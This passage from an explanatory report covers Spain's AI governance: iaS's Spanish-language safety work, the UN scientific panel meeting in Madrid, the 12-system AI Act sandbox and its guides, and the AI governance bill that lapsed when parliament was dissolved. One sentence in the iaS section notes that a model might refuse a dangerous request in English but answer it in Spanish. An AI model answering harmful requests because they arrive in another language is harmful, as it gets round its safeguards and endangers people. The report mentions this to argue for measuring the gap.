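iaS's *Hub de seguridad de la IA* reports 17 sessions in Spanish since February 2026, with more than 1,000 people signing up and 416 coming back at least once. Its speakers have worked or collaborated with AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and with campaign groups such as PauseAI. iaS also helps professionals to move into the field. In January 2027 it will begin an online course on strategy for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual work.

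iaS's case for working in Spanish is partly about power, since the leading developers are mostly in the United States, Britain and China and make most of their decisions in English. The group also makes the technical argument that researchers design safety tests for language models in English, while the models' behaviour varies between languages and types of risk. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Spanish. iaS wants to measure such differences and pass the evidence to regulators and developers.

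This work would be useful, and it is specific enough for others to check. But so far iaS has highlighted results on attendance and satisfaction, which show that there is an audience in Spanish but don't measure how safe the models are. A published comparison of how several models respond in the two languages would be a stronger contribution.

Civio and iaS would need different things from the law. Civio deals with systems that public bodies already use, some of them very simple, and wants to see the code and documents. iaS is more concerned about what the most powerful models could do, including models that no Spanish authority has built or bought. Reading a model's code would not show everything it could do, so people need to test it before and after release. In principle, a country can both publish BOSCO's code and test advanced models, though the two tasks may compete for the attention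 of a small agency such as AESIA.

The government shares the concern about language. In September 2026 López proposed an alliance of "middle powers" for trustworthy AI and argued that Spain and Mexico should protect the place of Spanish in AI models against English and Chinese. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank on international affairs, works on related questions and studies technology as a matter of foreign policy and European competitiveness.

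### Meetings in Madrid

The most prominent international meeting in Madrid this year was that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. López announced the dates, 22 to 24 April 2026, when he presented the Ideas Laboratory. The negotiations to create the panel, led jointly by Spain and Costa Rica, ended in August 2025. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 independent experts, who include Román Orús from Spain. They write an annual report on the evidence about AI for governments to discuss at the UN. The panel can influence what governments believe about the risks, but it does not make rules for them.

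The local organisations mostly meet at each other's events. At the 2020 presentation where Avezuela called for regulation, the other speakers included Salazar, Benjamins and Gómez de Ágreda of OdiseIA and the AI researcher Nuria Oliver. Civio held its own event on algorithms and public administration in 2025, and OdiseIA plans a summit for February 2027. The organisations exchange arguments at these events, but binding decisions are made elsewhere, as in the BOSCO case, which the Supreme Court heard on 8 July 2025.

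## What did Spain's sandbox achieve, and what became of the AI bill?

Spain's sandbox helped companies prepare 12 high-risk AI systems for the AI Act, and 11 of them had completed the sandbox by June 2026. The main result is a set of 16 public guides. The authorities have published very little about what the tests found in each system. The AI governance bill, which would have allowed more sandboxes, lapsed four months later.

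### From the decree to the first call

The government announced the sandbox in June 2022 but only gave it a legal basis in November 2023, with BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023). The EU was still negotiating the AI Act, so the decree used the Council's November 2022 position as its reference.

Under the decree, each company agrees a plan with SEDIA that covers the main requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. The company changes its system, checks the result itself and sends SEDIA the documents. If SEDIA finds problems, the company has three months to correct them or it must leave the sandbox. Otherwise, it presents its self-assessment and takes responsibility for it. Companies that pass this stage also draw up a plan for monitoring the system once customers are using it.

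The self-assessment has no legal effect outside the sandbox. Participants receive no money, and they remain liable if they harm someone through negligence or by breaking the rules.

SEDIA opened the first call only in December 2024, when the AI Act was already in force. SEDIA's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), a set of slides for applicants, lists 30 points out of 100 for the system's impact on society, business or the public interest, 25 for the type of organisations taking part, which favoured small companies, and 20 for innovation. Explainability and respect for the Charter of Digital Rights were worth at most five points each, so an opaque system could be admitted. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a sandbox is a good place to find out whether a company can make its system clearer.

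SEDIA received 44 applications. The names of those that reached the scoring stage are public, in the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Relación de solicitudes admitidas a la fase de valoración*. They include a triage tool for social services and a Galician health service tool for searching medical records, neither of which won a place. On 3 April 2025 SEDIA provisionally selected 12 systems, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025):

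| Area | Provider | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Scores people's credit from their bank transactions |
| Essential services | Galician technology research foundation | Processes transcripts of emergency calls |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks buyers' ages at vending machines |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Recognises faces in crowds |
| Employment | Adevinta Jobs (InfoJobs) | Ranks applicants for a job |
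| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Detects incidents in transport networks |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Protects data flows in electricity metering |
| Machinery | Airbus | Answers operators' questions about their instructions |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain | Helps to treat and prevent sleep problems |
| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Monitors patients through automated phone calls |
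| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of diseases such as diabetes |

The 12 systems cover a wide range, but none came from education, law enforcement or migration, although the call also invited systems for those areas. The trial therefore offers little direct experience of some of the uses where a mistake by the state can do the most harm.

### Fourteen months of work

The work began in April 2025 and had three phases: training and advice, analysis and adaptation of the systems, and support with compliance. According to SEDIA's slides, participants would study a guide to each requirement, list where their systems fell short, and fix the gaps in short rounds of development with help from outside experts. They would then rehearse the conformity assessment that a high-risk system must pass before sale. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published*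 (2025) adds that the tests covered error rates, robustness, demographic bias, paperwork and human oversight.

SEDIA held the closing event on 12 June 2026 and gave diplomas to 11 systems. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), its announcement of the event, does not name the twelfth system or explain what happened to it. The decree allowed companies to withdraw at any time and required SEDIA to end the trial for any company that could not correct its problems in time. Other developers would learn much more from a company that tried for a year and could not meet the requirements than from one that lost interest, and the ministry could say which happened without revealing trade secrets.

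### A job site and a camera system

Adevinta Jobs, the company behind the job site InfoJobs, entered the sandbox with a program that ranks job applicants, a common example in discussions of the AI Act. The program compares each applicant's CV with the requirements of the vacancy and calculates how well they match. Adevinta is the provider, and the employers who advertise on the site are the deployers.

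The Act will require Adevinta to examine its data for bias, document how the program works and let recruiters understand and disregard the ranking. The last requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, because recruiters can't correct the scores of applicants they never look at. If 400 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the first 50 CVs, the other 350 are in effect rejected without anyone having decided to reject them. Adevinta might do better to show recruiters a few lower-ranked candidates as well, or to warn them when the scores are too close for the order to mean much.

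Herta Security's BioSurveillance recognises faces on video and can identify many people at once in busy, changing places. Its legal position depends first on who uses it and why. The Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in publicly accessible places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing child, preventing an imminent attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. The decree excluded the same use from the sandbox, with much the same exceptions. The ministry's description does not make clear whether Herta meant its system for the police, private venues or both.

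Where the Act allows such a system, it is high-risk and faces stricter checks than a hiring tool. In most cases two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An outside body must also assess the system unless the provider has applied harmonised standards, most of which do not exist yet. The second person's check matters because even rare errors add up in a crowd. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would flag about 50 at a football match with 50,000 spectators. Unlike job applicants, who know they have applied for something, people in a crowd may never learn that a camera compared their faces with a list.

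### The 16 guides

AESIA published the guides on 16 December 2025. Two are introductions, and thirteen deal with technical requirements such as risk management, data governance, transparency and cybersecurity. The last is a checklist that providers and deployers can use to go through their obligations.

The guides are not binding and are meant to fill a gap until the harmonised standards arrive. A company that follows them still has to prove that it complies with the Act, but the guide on data governance can save a small company weeks of working out what the term means for its own product.

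AESIA's guides have two advantages over OdiseIA's GuIA of 2022. The Act was final by the time AESIA published them, and SEDIA had tried out earlier versions on companies with real products. But they came out in December, six months before the trial ended, so they could not include everything the companies learned. AESIA also promised to update them once the EU had approved the Digital Omnibus amendment. The amendment took effect in July 2026, so anyone using a guide should check whether their version predates it.

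### Was it worth it?

At the closing event María González Veracruz, the head of SEDIA, said that regulation "is not a brake on innovation" and can bring competitiveness and trust. This may be true for some products, since a hospital might well prefer a monitoring system whose maker can show how it tested for errors. But the ministry offered no figures on sales, investment or compliance costs to support the claim. The 44 applications show that companies wanted free help with the rules, but not that they wanted the rules themselves. The ministry had itself presented the sandbox as a way to reduce the regulatory burden on small firms.

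Some criticism came before the trial began. CECU (2023), a consumer federation that belongs to IA Ciudadana, welcomed the plan to include public bodies but objected that the draft decree copied the Council's version of the AI Act almost directly. The European Parliament's committees had voted for stronger protections, including an assessment of each high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, and CECU wanted the sandbox to test that assessment too. It also warned that Spain might test systems that the final Act would ban, such as facial recognition in public places.

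The long delay solved much of the problem with the draft, because SEDIA could use the final Act's list of high-risk uses by the time it opened the call. CECU's other concerns persisted. The decree requires companies to report on how their changes affected the gender gap, but not to assess the effects on fundamental rights more broadly. SEDIA also did select a facial recognition system for crowds, though the final Act restricts such systems rather than banning them in every case.

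Twelve systems is a small sample, and a single ranking program cannot show how difficult the Act will be for every company that makes such programs. SEDIA could reply that it was running a pilot and that working closely with a few companies was more useful than holding a seminar for hundreds. This is a good answer as long as others can learn from those companies' experience.

Secrecy makes it difficult to judge what the sandbox achieved. Before the decree appeared, Arellano Toledo of the Complutense University of Madrid predicted in *El sandbox regulatorio en España para la implementación del Reglamento Europeo* that confidentiality would play an enormous part in the trial and its results. The paper also pointed out that a good result would not guarantee a company the right to offer its service. The decree then allowed SEDIA to use what it learned from the trial in guides and reports, but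 required it to remove anything that could identify a company unless that company agreed.

Companies need some protection, because few would show a regulator their system's faults if competitors could read about them. But SEDIA could protect them and still report, for example, how many of the 12 systems had a measurable demographic bias at the start, how many had reduced it by the end, and how many hours the paperwork took. When it opened the call, SEDIA promised a report of results. The closing announcement mentions the guides but gives no such figures.

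The people these systems judge had no formal place in the trial. The decree lets "users" take part, but by that it means the organisations that use a system, which in InfoJobs's case would be employers, not applicants. CECU had asked for specialised civil society groups to help set the quality criteria for data. The government has since made some room for such groups on the advisory committee of AESIA's Ideas Laboratory. Civil society, unions and foundations share up to seven seats there, the same number as business, according to La Moncloa, the prime minister's office. But the committee discusses AI in general, which is a poor substitute for asking job applicants what they would want to know about a ranking.

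CNMC (2023), Spain's competition authority, warned that a badly designed sandbox could distort markets, and recommended more concrete selection criteria. The government answered in the decree's preamble that participants would gain no competitive advantage because everyone could read the guides. This is only partly convincing, since the 12 providers also received a year of free personal advice. The published scoring system did, however, provide the clearer criteria that CNMC had requested.

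After the trial ended, Justo Hidalgo, AI director of the digital business association Adigital, argued in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita* (2026) that sandboxes should be permanent and share a common European design. He wants them to improve the support companies receive without relaxing the rules, which is close to what SEDIA did, but on a larger scale.

### Who advised the companies

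SEDIA appointed 40 expert advisers in June 2025, about two months after the work began. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización* (2025) lists their names. The advisers were unpaid, had to be independent of the companies in the trial and signed confidentiality agreements. The independence rule is sensible but narrow, because an adviser could meet it while working for a competitor or for a consultancy that sells help with the AI Act. The list does not give the advisers' employers.

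The list includes Asunción Gómez-Pérez, who appears to be the AI professor who sat on OdiseIA's first board, but not Idoia Salazar, OdiseIA's president.

Salazar's absence is surprising because two of her biographies describe her as working with the government on the sandbox, a national AI seal and the design of AESIA. The World Economic Forum's *Idoia Ana Salazar Garcia* also lists her as co-founder and joint chief executive of Raight.ai, which works on responsible AI projects. The Tech Show Madrid biography does not mention the company.

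BOE's *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2023) confirms her association's part in the seal. The ministry awarded the contract for it to a joint venture between Deloitte and OdiseIA, whose bid of €1,644,628 was the lower of two. An EU-funded programme paid for the work. The tender also covered studies of test environments for AI, which may be the sandbox work mentioned in the biographies, but the notice lists only the seal under the joint venture's part of the contract.

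None of this shows that Salazar did anything improper. Raight.ai was not one of the 12 providers, and a government that wants a seal for trustworthy AI will naturally turn to people who know the subject. But someone who helps to design official schemes while running a company in the same field may learn early what the state will require. The independence rule for the 40 advisers did not apply to her, because she was not one of them. OdiseIA could resolve most of this concern by publishing a short statement of what she did on the sandbox, when she did it, and whether anyone paid for it.

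### What the AI governance bill would have changed

The government approved the AI governance bill on 26 May 2026, and parliament published the full text in June. The bill would add the national rules that the AI Act leaves to each country.

It would have let supervisory authorities set up more sandboxes, each within its own sector. Every sandbox would have had to include the authorities that make policy for the sector and those that protect the fundamental rights at stake. The 2023 decree let SEDIA bring other authorities into its meetings but did not guarantee rights bodies a seat.

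In a trial of facial recognition, for example, the data protection authority would probably have had to take part from the start. This could have helped companies as well as the public, because companies' protection from privacy fines depends on that authority's involvement. But the bill would not have gone as far as CECU wanted, because a public authority can defend people's rights without consulting them.

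In June, ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported the data protection authority's concern about the bill, with the warning that "society must be vigilant".

By then, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez was making AI regulation a political cause. On 21 September he presented a plan called IA360 and said that self-regulation does not work, as reported in Euronews' *Sánchez pide poner límites a la IA* (2026). On 1 October he compared letting the industry regulate itself to putting a fox in charge of the henhouse, and called for legal obligations and government supervision.

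Four days later Sánchez called an election, and the bill that would have provided some of this was lost. According to González Senosiain's *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (2026), he announced the dissolution of parliament on 5 October, just after Congress had rejected two government decrees on rented housing. His speech lasted more than nine minutes and included about five seconds on AI. The dissolution took effect the next day. It ended work on every unfinished bill, 309 in total according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026). A bill can come back only if someone tables it in the new parliament and it goes through the whole procedure again.

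Job applicants and employees still have some protection. González Senosiain notes that a separate rule, in force since 5 October, requires companies to explain in writing the algorithms involved in decisions about a person's employment. But new sandboxes lost their expected legal basis. At the closing event in June, AESIA had said it would open further calls under the bill.

### After the November election

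The conservative People's Party (PP) won the election on 29 November, and Sánchez's Socialists lost ground. With almost 90% of the vote counted, the PP had 133 of the 350 seats in Congress, enough for an absolute majority with Vox, a party further to the right, according to Europa Press's *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox* (2026).

The result matters for the bill partly because the bill was for an organic law, the type the Spanish constitution requires for rules that develop fundamental rights. Organic laws need an absolute majority in Congress, so the PP could pass a new version with Vox but not alone. The two parties could also rewrite the bill or leave it out of their programme.

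They cannot repeal the AI Act. Spain still needs its own rules on penalties, and it must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027. A new government could probably meet the sandbox deadline without a new AI law. The 2023 decree relied on an existing start-up law that lets the government create temporary test environments, and ministers could use that law again. Such a decree could also give the rights authorities the seat they would have had under the bill.
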